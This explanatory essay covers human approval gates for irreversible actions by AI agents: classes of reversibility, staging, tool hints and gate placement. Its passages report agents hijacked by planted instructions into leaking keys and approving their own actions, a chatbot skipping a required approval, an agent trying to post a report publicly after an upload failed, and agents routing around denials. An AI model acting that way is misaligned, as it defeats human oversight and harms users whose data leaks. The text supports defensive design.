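# Human approval before irreversible actions by AI agents, and the risk of misleading model-written summaries

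## Agents, approvals and irreversible actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request to run a command, call an outside service or change a file. Agents use these calls to delete records, send messages, move money and publish text. Some of these actions cannot be undone, so many systems require human approval for them, meaning that a person must say yes or no before the software acts. The arrangement is old, much like a second signature on a cheque, but with agents the requests come far more often, and the model requesting the action frequently also writes the description the person reads before deciding.

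### One tool call, from proposal to result

Suppose a company tells its support agent to close the accounts of customers who left last year. The model receives the instruction with a list of available tools and outputs a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool, such as `delete_account`, and a customer number. No account has been closed yet, because a model can only emit text. The software around it, called the harness, checks the tool call and runs it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle in which the model receives a view of the current state and picks an action, the harness executes it, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. The harness also sets limits, such as a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout, because the loop could otherwise run indefinitely.

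A control belongs between the arrival of the call and its execution. At that point the harness checks the call against its rules and then runs it, refuses it or pauses for approval. This pause is an approval gate, a step at which the workflow stops until a person or an authorised reviewer says yes or no. The person who answers is the approver. She may see information from the harness, which holds the exact call, or a model-written summary, which is the agent's own prose account of what it did or is about to do. The summary can differ from the call, and the approver often has no easy way to tell.

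If she says yes, the harness runs the deletion and records it in the execution log, a list of tool calls kept by the harness, not the agent. If she says no, the agent still needs a response. In *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, an agent using programming interfaces gets an error message describing the denied access. Its next step depends on a setting in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any task. In "Ask" mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In "Skip" mode, it suggests a workaround that avoids the blocked resource or asks how to proceed. Because the agent can usually continue the task after a refusal, an auditor should want to know what it tried next.

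Then the loop goes round again. If four hundred customers left last year, it may go round four hundred times.

### Undo, repair, and neither

Moving a file to another folder is reversible because someone can move it back without losing anything. Charging a customer's card the wrong amount is compensable, which means that a later action, called compensation, can make up for it without undoing it. A refund corrects the balance, but both entries stay on the statement, and the customer may have been overdrawn in between. Sending an e-mail to somebody outside the company is irreversible because the sender cannot make the recipient forget it. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can restore the earlier state or prevent the harm. For the e-mail, this is at about the time the message leaves the company's servers.

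Which of these labels fits an action depends on the circumstances, so the name of the command is a poor guide. Deleting a file can be undone if last night's backup still holds it, but is final if there is no backup. The account deletion could fall under any of the three headings, depending on whether the company keeps closed accounts for a month and what else happens on closure. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes a related point with an instruction to delete all temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has organised the project, which a list of forbidden commands doesn't capture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded, among other things, that permission systems should make reversibility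 clearer.

### Where the distinction comes from

Database engineers worked through much of this problem more than forty years ago. They grouped actions into transactions, which either take effect in full (commit) or leave no trace (abort). This is easy to guarantee for records on a disk but hard for anything outside the computer. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) sorts actions by what an abort requires. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, using a log that holds the old and new values. Gray gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples of real actions, which cannot be undone.

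Gray's solution is to defer real actions. While the transaction is open, the system only logs the operations it intends to perform. When the transaction commits, the system works through those log records and only then performs the operations. Each has a name, such as a sequence number, so that a crash and restart halfway through doesn't pay out the cash twice. Builders of agent systems would call this staging, which means preparing an action completely while holding back its outside effect. An approval gate before an irreversible step is something like Gray's commit point, with a person making the decision. Gray counts commitment itself as a real action, and this fits the comparison because an approver can't take back an approval the harness has already acted on.

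The same paper describes compensating for a finished transaction with a further one. If a company underpays someone, for example, it corrects the error with another transaction that pays the difference. Gray's longer example is a human travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a finished transaction with another firm, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agent can't abort the bookings and has to cancel each one. Gray proposed that each step, when it runs, should return the name and parameters of its compensating transaction, and that the system should log these in case the whole plan fails. Where nothing better exists, the compensating transaction might just send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". The drawback of compensation is that outsiders see the intermediate steps before anybody knows whether the whole plan will succeed.

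*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) named this pattern. It addressed a performance problem in which long transactions hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones. A saga is a long transaction that programmers can write as a sequence of smaller ones, with other work running in between. The database system guarantees that either all of the smaller transactions complete or compensating transactions run "to amend a partial execution" that has already taken place.

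An agent's task of forty tool calls resembles a saga more than a single transaction, because it has no natural commit at the end and each step may be visible outside as soon as it runs. The analogy fails in two ways. In the systems Gray had in mind, a programmer knows the operations beforehand and can supply a compensating action for each, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and some will have no compensating action prepared. Also, a database commits after mechanical checks, whereas the decision at an approval gate depends on what a person believes is about to happen.

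### Forms of approval in use

Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask a person for approval while the agent is running. Sixteen let users limit which files, tools or networks the agent can access, and 14 let them write rules in advance. Most mature products combine all three. The catalogue relies on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so it may miss mechanisms that vendors haven't disclosed.

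Approval per command is the most common form. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of shell commands in its default mode. Manus, a general-purpose agent, does so for terminal commands, and ChatGPT Actions for calls to outside services. The main advantage is that the approver can judge a concrete step just before it happens. But Wang and colleagues note that one request to rework a login module can trigger dozens of prompts and lead to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

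Batching puts several related operations under one decision. In the example of the closed accounts, the approver would see a list of four hundred customer numbers and approve or reject them all at once. The catalogue's example of batching is IsolateGPT, a research prototype designed to reduce the number of prompts without hiding the individual actions. The protection that remains depends on whether anyone reads the list.

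Approval per plan moves the decision earlier. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, has the user approve a plan first and the finished code changes later. A plan is easier to understand than a string of commands, but the user approves it before the tool calls exist, so another safeguard has to make sure that the calls stay within the plan.

Zhou and colleagues use the term "post-execution review" for approval at the end of a task, when the agent has acted and a person inspects the results before the system commits them or moves on. Programmers are used to this, and it works well for code because proposed changes usually sit in a separate branch, a form of staging, until somebody merges them. It works poorly for a payment or a message, which has already been sent by the time the person reviews it. Users also seem to dislike it. Salerno and colleagues report an experiment by a different team, also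 led by a Zhou, in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at points inside the task to a single confirmation at the end. This preference supports asking for approval during the task, though it is weaker evidence than a count of caught errors would be.

The remaining form is an automatic reviewer, a model or rule set that allows or blocks tool calls in a person's place. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) ran hands-on tests of five commercial agents in late May and early June. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automatic review by a language model that was off by default and, once enabled, covered every tool in the session. They also point to an "auto mode" in Claude Code in which a model decides on all actions. These findings make it hard to maintain Wang and colleagues' claim that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an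 action is safe.

The Claude chatbot sometimes used a tool without asking even when the tool was set to "Needs approval", and the two researchers found no way to prevent this except by withdrawing access to the tool. In the instance they document, the chatbot created an e-mail draft, and the browser console showed that the request carried a tag marking approval as not required. Asked why, the chatbot answered that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The decision is defensible because a draft is easy to reverse, but the setting's label led users to expect that a person would have to approve the action. The tag is stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer because it records what the software did, while the answer is an explanation produced afterwards.

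Michael and Roesner also distinguish between two roles for the person approving an action, and the difference matters when reading any vendor's description. In some systems, the user's review is the only check, so nobody else will catch a problem the user misses. In others, the system has already detected a rule violation, and the user decides whether to make an exception. The dialog on the screen may look the same in both cases.

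Systems also differ in when they ask. Some pause before every action, others only when a call would leave the sandbox (a closed environment with restricted files and network access), matches a dangerous pattern or falls under a rule that the user wrote. The answers on offer vary more than one might expect, as the catalogue by Wang and colleagues brings out:

| Answers on offer | Example | Effect of the answer |
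|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions | Settles this one call |
| Allow, deny or always allow | Claude Code | A stored yes also covers later calls of the same kind |
| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain, a library for building agents | The approver can change the parameters before the call runs |
| Allow, warn, require a further check or deny | Administrator settings in Cursor, a code editor | Different levels of approval carry different permissions |
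| Approve with comments | Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework | The approver can attach remarks or changes |

The most common arrangement in production is to save a user's approval and apply it to later actions, so each saved approval widens what the agent may do without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also want a way to tell the agent whether a denial applies to this action or to the whole approach. A plain "deny" doesn't specify which, and an agent that interprets it narrowly will look for another way to get the same result.

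### Two ways an approval can be empty

An approval can come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Suppose an agent works through a list of customer complaints, sends each customer a letter and then presents its work for confirmation. Even if the approver reads every line carefully and rejects all of it, the letters have already gone out, and her refusal prevents only what the agent would have done next. A similar but less obvious problem occurs when the final "publish" button requires approval but an earlier step has already placed the text on a public test server. The dialog, the click and the log entry look the same as they would if the approval had come in time.

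Even when an agent asks for approval at the right point, before anything has happened, the approver can agree to something other than what will run. The agent's summary may describe the removal of temporary files when the command deletes the whole directory, or mention a refund but omit that it goes to a new account. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model may have misunderstood its own command or left out the important detail when summarizing it. Showing the exact command helps only approvers who can read it. Wang and colleagues observe that file edits and plans get the most detailed displays, such as line-by-line comparisons of file changes, while the per-command prompts that make up most of daily use typically show a single raw line.

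An approval step can fail because the request comes too late or because its description is misleading, and fixing one fault does not fix the other. An accurate description of a payment that has already been sent only notifies the reviewer. If the request comes in time but misdescribes the payment, the reviewer approves something other than what they intended.

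## Finding the points of no return and moving them later

When an approval request comes too late, it is usually because nobody identified the point of no return beforehand. To find it, the builder lists every effect that each tool call in the workflow has outside the agent. For each effect, the builder then notes whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who has the power to do it, and how long that stays possible.

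The list has to contain effects, because a single tool call often has several. A call that closes a customer's account may also cancel a subscription, send a goodbye e-mail and pass the cancellation on to a marketing partner. The e-mail can't be recalled, even though one command restores the database record. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies each call by its worst effect, which is a sensible rule for anyone classifying calls by hand.

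### Three questions for every effect

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an effect fully restorable: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change already has the right to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. For example, it may show exactly which permissions a user had yesterday, while the agent's account has no right to set them again.

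Time limits should have their own column, since most options to undo an action expire. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line driven by a language model, proposes that services return the deadline and conditions for an undo with every response. Where one service calls another, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole chain. The proposal also allows for partial undo, as when a cloud provider lets a customer reverse an action but keeps the charge. Until services return this information, the builder has to find the limits in contracts and documentation.

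The answers sort the effects into five classes. Three are already familiar, and Waghmare and Sufi add one for calls that change nothing and another for damage that takes outside help to repair.

| Class | What the way back requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading an order in the company's own database |
| Reversible | A saved earlier state, the right to write it back, and no outside observer | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
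| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an effort that nobody can bound | Regaining a lost administrator account |
| Irreversible | No way back exists | Sending private data to a stranger |

Anything the builder can't classify goes in the last class until somebody has looked into it. A rule that moves a call to a milder class should match a narrow, safe form of call, not just check that alarming words are absent. For instance, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

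People will disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were milder. These ratings are poor evidence for or against the draft's accuracy, particularly because he approved 139 of them in batches from an AI system's suggestions. The reasons for the differences are more useful. They included assumptions about whether outsiders could see the change and who would carry out the recovery, so it helps to record those assumptions next to the class.

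An undo command also needs to be tested under realistic conditions. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi edited a file as an agent would, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. Restoring it removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's work from all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. Where both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

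Undo failed in a different way in Git, the version-control system. After a colleague had committed on top of the agent's commit, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. These few cases were constructed, so they don't give a failure rate. They do suggest adding a fourth question to the list, which is what other people have since built on the changed state.

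### What each kind of effect leaves behind

Destruction is the kind of irreversible action most people think of first, and often the easiest to make reversible, since making a copy beforehand solves most of the problem. Things nobody thought of as data are harder to protect. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. In the Chromium and Firefox set-ups they tested, reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box but not from a rich-text editor. In Safari, it recovered neither.

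Money can usually be recovered, but only if the recipient or a bank cooperates, and a hasty repair can cause more damage. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, analyse a payment whose confirmation never arrives. If the agent pays again, it may pay twice, and if it orders a refund to be safe, it may refund a payment that never went through. Any procedure for reversing a payment therefore has to include a way to check with the provider whether it went through.

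Someone who messages an outsider can at least send a correction. Publishing a post is worse because the company doesn't know who has read it and can't write to them.

Companies often make legal commitments in messages. Trofimov and Novikov give the examples of an offer letter that goes out while the hiring approval is still pending and a supplier who acts on an offer that the company later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has done in the meantime. The company's lawyers should decide whether it may withdraw at all, and their answer belongs in the list too.

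Granting access can be hard to reverse, even though revoking a permission takes a second, because the holder may already have copied files or created more keys that revocation doesn't affect. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access among the effects that are hard to recover from. They class disclosure as irreversible without exception, and their rules forbid any local override that lowers this classification while the data still goes out.

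An agent can also disclose information in a step usually classed as a read. To fetch a web page, the agent sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can include any information the agent puts there. Suppose a hospital's agent searches an outside medical site for a patient's name and diagnosis. The search changes nothing in the hospital's systems, so the label "read-only" would be accurate in that sense, but the site's operator now has the patient's name and diagnosis in a server log.

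Waghmare and Sufi estimated how much this matters by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against different approval rules. One rule required approval only before writes. Under a second rule, a web request also counted as irreversible once the agent had read any data, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. The first rule would have paused 18 of those actions, and the second would have paused all 29. The 11 actions that only the second rule would have paused were all web retrievals.

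Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule triggered 1,904 approval requests and the first triggered 1,895. The extra protection therefore added only nine requests in this data, though the attack count leaves out 18 further successful attacks because no single action could be blamed for them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a baseline in which read-only operations proceed without review. That is reasonable only for reads that stay inside a company's own systems.

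### Magentic-UI's action guard

No list can cover every click, because the same "click" tool call may open a menu on a web page or order a sofa. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for this situation, built into a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files.

Developers first mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. When an agent proposes an action marked "always", such as uploading a file, the guard puts a yes-or-no question to the user. An action marked "never", such as scrolling, runs at once. A "maybe", such as clicking a button, goes to a judge, which is a language model with its own instructions. The judge receives the proposed action and the history of the task, and it checks four things:

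- consequences for a person's safety or security
- changes that are irreversible or take complex steps to undo
- effects on data integrity, privacy or important system state
- effects on other users or outside parties

The judge must answer YES if any of them applies or if it is unsure, and the user is then asked whether to approve the action. If the judge answers NO, the action runs.

The examples in the instructions don't quite fit together. Code that creates files without approval should go to the user, yet "creating or opening files" also appears among the things that need no approval. A model has to guess which file creations need approval.

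The evaluation is weak evidence that the guard itself works. Mozannar and colleagues tested the complete system in 24 adversarial scenarios, including requests for private keys, fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None of the attacks worked in the default configuration. But according to their notes, the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user to approve it in 15 scenarios. In three more, it ignored the planted instructions. In another three, it asked permission to read a private file that it could not have read even with approval, because the file was outside its sandbox.

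The judge may have contributed to these results, but nobody can tell how much, because Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many harmful actions it let through or how many harmless ones it stopped.

In another test, with the protections switched off, planted instructions got the agent to leak private keys, create a lasting access key for GitHub, and log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. The protections as a set clearly have some effect. In the default configuration, blocking the interface's address prevented the self-approval.

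Twelve people tried the system in a separate study. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted approvals for payments, e-mails and subscriptions. The objection to cart approvals is reasonable, because the user can easily remove the item. A judge instructed to answer YES when unsure will produce some unnecessary approval requests like this one.

A more basic objection to the middle class, "maybe", is that it relies on a model's judgement. AWS advises against letting a model classify risk if it is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could manipulate it into giving a low rating. Magentic-UI's judge reads the task history, which may include text from a hostile page. AWS recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's opinion as an optional input that the rules check again. One way to combine the two designs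 is to keep the three marks but use "maybe" for fewer actions. Fixed rules could send form submissions and the checkout pages of known shops straight to the user, leaving the judge only clicks for which a wrong answer would do little harm.

### Labels from the makers of tools

Tool developers could do some of this work in advance. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and the application the user works in, called the host, forwards the model's calls to them. The server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, covering whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it deals with outside parties. The defaults are cautious, so a tool with no hints counts as one that makes destructive changes, can't safely run twice and deals with outside parties.

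Hints are not binding, and the maintainers acknowledge in their own review of the scheme (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Model Context Protocol's reference documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns developers never to base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. Honest developers also make mistakes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) covers tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and urges developers to disclose when a tool changes data or sends it to outside services.

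Even a truthful hint can mislead, because the protocol defines "destructive" as the opposite of "additive". Sending an e-mail adds a message and destroys nothing, so a developer could mark it non-destructive in good faith. A yes-or-no hint also can't record a deadline, a cancellation fee or the name of the person who can restore the data. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes, the result differed from their draft labels for 118 of 481 tools, and the translation couldn't produce the compensable class. If approval were required for that class or above, relying on the hints would have let through 20 tools that the draft labels stopped, and stopped 41 that the draft labels let through. The draft labels are themselves unverified, so these figures show how often the two disagree, not how often the hints are wrong.

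Most tools lack a usable hint anyway. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. The destructive field was present on 65.8 percent, but it is meaningful only for tools not marked read-only, which left 12.9 percent. One publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools, but excluding it hardly changed the 12.9 percent figure. In a sample of 1,856 tools, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints of any kind on 325.

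Most hosts also ignore the hints they get. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits through their source code. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing, because the host either asked for approval before every ordinary call or never asked. Only Codex CLI used the hints to decide whether to ask.

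Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked the user for approval unless a tool carried a hint marking it as safe. They paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools. The share of pairs in which the tool could run without an enforced human approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. The remaining pairs mostly involve destructive tools wrongly marked as safe. But among tools that had looked suspicious and turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent.

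It therefore makes sense to let hints raise a tool's class more readily than they lower it. A "destructive" hint can raise the class whoever wrote it, since a dishonest server operator gains little by attracting scrutiny. A "read-only" hint should lower the class only if the builder trusts the server, has tried the tool and has pinned its version, because the next release may behave differently.

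### Holding effects back

Once the list exists, the builder can often change the workflow so that the point of no return comes later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents much the same deferral that Gray proposed for databases. The system sits between the agent and its tools, keeping changes to local files in a shadow copy and holding messages and outside requests in an outbox. At the end, it checks the task as a whole, then either applies the file changes and sends what is in the outbox, or discards both.

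Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Without protection, all 45 effects went through. Adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, though the real products might do better. Cordon stopped all 45. Mean task time fell by about a quarter compared with unprotected execution, but that figure excludes the time spent waiting for approval, which is the delay a user would notice.

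Simpler methods can help a lot, such as having the agent save a message as a draft. This takes almost no effort, and the approver can read the exact text that will go out. It fails if the draft sits in a shared folder where the recipient can already see it, or if the draft is out of date by the time it is sent, as an apology written on Monday may be by Thursday.

Delayed sending holds each message in a queue for minutes or hours. This slows every message in order to catch a few bad ones. It also only helps if someone checks the queue during the delay, so a ten-minute hold at three in the morning helps very little.

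A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it, for example by listing the files that a clean-up would remove. The tool's developer has to build the dry run and keep it consistent with the real command. The result reflects only the state of the system at the time of the dry run, so if files arrive before the deletion, the command will remove more files than the approver agreed to.

Payment holds reserve money without moving it. Trofimov and Novikov describe such holds as provisional effects and say the provider has to declare their visibility, expiry and release conditions. The customer can't spend the money during the hold, and if the hold expires before the approver gets to it, the workflow has nothing to release. Some interactions can't be held at all. For example, an agent negotiating a price has to send the other side an offer to learn how they react.

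Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and destroys it only after a set period. During that period, the company pays to store data that a customer may have a legal right to have erased. Soft deletion offers no protection if the agent can also run the command that permanently erases the marked records.

The same weakness affects backups, with worse consequences. An agent told to free disk space may well delete last month's snapshots, since they are large and nobody has opened them. If it damages the live data a week later, there is nothing to restore. Backups should be kept under an account whose credentials the agent never holds, with a minimum retention period that the agent's account can't shorten. Somebody should also restore from them now and then to check that they work.

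Waghmare and Sufi set strict conditions for treating a call as reversible because a copy has been saved. The deployment must declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps it, and it must confirm that the copy succeeded before the call runs. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. In their replay, only 15 of 59 recorded file changes qualified, and saving copies removed just one approval request from the harmless runs. Copies are worth making for recovery, but they don't seem to reduce the approver's work much.

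### Undo after the fact

Several systems let an agent act and then undo its actions or compensate for them. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM has a language model write compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them depending on a measure of severity. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole agent run as a database transaction, which commits only if the run meets the conditions of the task.

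These designs suit files, settings and servers. They help less with payments and messages, and the clean-up actions need a separate class. A compensating refund, for example, is itself a payment and does harm if it is wrong.

The state that a product's "rollback" restores also matters. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's information and its effects on the world. Returning a conversation to an earlier point resets the information but not the effects, so the agent may send the same message again because it no longer has a record of the first one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found rollback of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and undo for outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

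### A refund, before and after staging

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles complaints, and a customer writes that an €80 kettle arrived broken. The agent takes eight steps. The fees and deadlines below are invented, and a real shop would take them from its own contracts and systems. "Release" means the moment when the shop lets the prepared steps take effect.

| Step and effect | Way back at first | Time limit and class at first | Staged version and way back | Time limit and class after staging |
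|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order in the shop's database; nothing changes | Not needed | None; no effect | Unchanged | None; no effect |
| 2. Send name and address to an outside fraud checker; private data leaves | None | Ends when the request leaves; irreversible | Check a copy of the fraud list held in the shop; nothing leaves | None; no effect |
| 3. Set the order to "refunded"; the accounts system copies this at night | Write the old value back | Until 2 a.m.; reversible | Use a draft field that the nightly copy skips; clear it | Until release; reversible |
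| 4. Order a return label; the courier books a collection | Cancel for €3 | Until noon the day before; compensable | Note the price from the courier's published list, order nothing; delete the note | Until release; reversible |
| 5. Refund €80 to the card; money leaves | Ask the customer to pay it back | No fixed limit and no certainty; hard to recover | Put the refund in the shop's own queue; remove it | Until release; reversible |
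| 6. E-mail the customer that the refund is on its way; a written promise | Send a correction | Ends on sending; irreversible | Save a draft; delete it | Until release; reversible |
| 7. Delete the customer's photos of the damage | Last night's backup, which lacks today's photos | None for new photos; irreversible | Soft deletion; restore from a bin that the agent can't empty | 30 days; reversible |
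| 8. Answer the customer's public review | Delete the answer | Until the first reader; irreversible | Save it unpublished; delete it | Until release; reversible |

In the first version, the agent passes its first point of no return at step 2, before it has decided anything about the refund. An approval request just before the payment would come too late to prevent the disclosure at step 2. After staging, steps 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all take effect at release, so one decision can cover them and a refusal still prevents them all. Step 2 no longer discloses anything, which is better than delaying the disclosure, but the shop now has to keep its copy of the fraud list up to date.

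Trofimov and Novikov point out that nothing above the tools can guarantee that irreversible effects on different services happen either all together or not at all, unless the services themselves take part in a joint commit. The shop should therefore release the refund first, under a fixed identifier so that a retry can't pay twice, and wait for the provider's confirmation before sending the e-mail and posting the public answer. If it sent those first and the payment then failed, it would have promised a refund in writing and on its review page without having paid it.

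The queue delays refunds. If the approver works office hours, a refund queued on Friday evening waits until Monday, and for an €80 kettle some shops will reasonably prefer an occasional wrong payment to the delay. The queue also offers no protection if the agent has a key to the payment provider, because the agent can then send the refund directly.

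## Placing the gate so that every path to the action crosses it

Staging helps only if the release has a gate that comes in time and that the agent can't avoid. A short calculation shows how much protection is lost when the gate comes late.

### What a refusal is worth

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if it goes through. With no gate, the expected loss is p·L. A gate changes this only when the approver spots the problem, which she does for a share d of the wrong actions (the detection rate). Her refusal then prevents whatever part of the loss hasn't happened yet. This is the recoverable share, r, which is 1 if nothing has been lost and 0 if everything has. The gate therefore saves p·d·r·L on average. Subtracting c, the cost of asking, gives its value:

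value of the gate = p·d·r·L − c

In this example, which uses invented figures, each batch of supplier payments is worth $100,000. Two percent of batches are wrong, and a wrong batch loses the full amount. The approver catches 60 percent of the wrong batches, and each request costs $20 in her time and the delay.

| Moment of the request | r | Average loss prevented | Value of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
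| Before release | 1 | $1,200 | $1,180 |
| When half the money is beyond recovery | 0.5 | $600 | $580 |
| After settlement, when the money has gone for good | 0 | $0 | −$20 |

The approver is just as careful in the last row as in the first. Better training or a clearer display would raise d, but with r at zero the company would still lose $20 on every request. The loss may be higher, because colleagues who know that someone approves the payments may stop checking them.

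The formula is rough. It leaves out good payments that the approver refuses by mistake, though a builder can add their average cost to c. Both p and d are also usually guesses. Guesses are good enough for comparing positions, since p, L and c hardly change from one minute to the next, while r can fall from 1 to 0 in a second. The sums in this example are so large that asking remains worthwhile until r drops below about 1.7 percent, when most of the money has already gone.

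A check after settlement can still stop later payments and start the repair sooner. If the agent will prepare tomorrow's batch from the same faulty supplier list, a reviewer who finds the fault today can stop tomorrow's payments, for which r is still 1. If a quick call to the bank recovers a tenth of the money already sent, r is 0.1 and the check is worth $100. But the company should call this step a review, so that nobody treats it as protection for the batch that has already settled.

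### Asking before the content exists

Asking for approval earlier keeps r high but can lower d sharply. If the company asks when the agent first proposes to pay this month's suppliers, no money has moved, so r is 1. But the batch has no amounts or account numbers yet, so the approver can judge only whether to pay suppliers and can't catch a wrong account number. If d falls to 5 percent, the gate is worth $80.

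Reviewing the bank statement afterwards has the opposite problem, because a reviewer might find 95 percent of the wrong payments but prevent none of the loss. The best place for the gate is where d times r is largest, usually just before release, when the batch is complete and the money is still in the account.

Plan approval is the most common early gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action. People evidently engage more with plans, but that doesn't mean they catch more harm, since a user may reject a plan simply because she wants the work done differently. Approving a plan before the payment amounts are set can't replace a gate before the payment.

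Checks on the user's request come even earlier. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has input guardrails, automatic checks on the text that starts the task. In a chain of agents, they run only for the first one, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. A request to cancel order 123 would pass such a check, which would not catch a later tool call that cancels order 132. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

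Even a gate in the right place can have the same problem as one placed too early if the approver takes long enough to answer, because the facts may change in the meantime. For example, an approver may open a request on Friday and answer it on Monday, after the supplier has changed its price. LangChain advises developers to recheck outside information such as prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the step that changes anything. If the new information would matter to the approver, the workflow should request approval again.

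### The path rule

A well-timed gate fails if the agent can go around it. The path rule requires every route from the start of a task to an irreversible action to cross a gate suited to that action. This includes error-handling routes, such as retries and fallbacks, which are easy to forget because they don't appear in a demonstration where everything works.

For example, a company might let an agent write reports and store them on an internal drive without approval, but require approval before it publishes one on the company's website. The workflow then has at least three routes:

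- **Storing:** write report → upload to internal drive → finished
- **Publishing:** write report → approval gate → publish on the website → finished
- **Fallback:** write report → upload to internal drive → upload fails → post on a public file-sharing site → finished

The builder put the gate on the publishing tool, but it needs to cover every way of giving outsiders access to the report. The fallback gives them access through a different tool, so it bypasses the gate.

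Adding a gate before the internal upload wouldn't fix this. The fallback would then cross a gate, but the approver would have agreed to an internal copy, not a public one. This is why the rule requires a suitable gate. A retry that pays twice raises a similar problem, because both payments come after the same gate, but the approver agreed to only one.

In an incident at Anthropic very close to the fallback route, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode denied the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The check worked because it applied to every call, including one that nobody had planned for. Anthropic says the reviewer now also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, so it can allow a command for one destination and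 deny the same command for another.

This example shows that an ordinary error can lead an agent towards disclosure without an attacker or a malicious instruction. It can't show how reliable the reviewer is, because it is a single case that Anthropic chose as one of three successes for an announcement of its own product. An agent can respond to a denial by looking for another route. Claude Code falls back to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

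Builders will find more of these routes by working backwards from the effect than by following the task forwards. For a refund, they would list the ways money or anything else of value could reach the customer. The agent might use the card provider, issue store credit, create a gift card, make a bank transfer through the accounts system or ask a second agent to do one of these.

A timeout also bypasses the gate if the workflow continues when nobody has answered within an hour. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system refuse the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Refusing will delay legitimate work whenever an approver is on holiday, so someone else needs the authority to answer.

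### Barrier coverage

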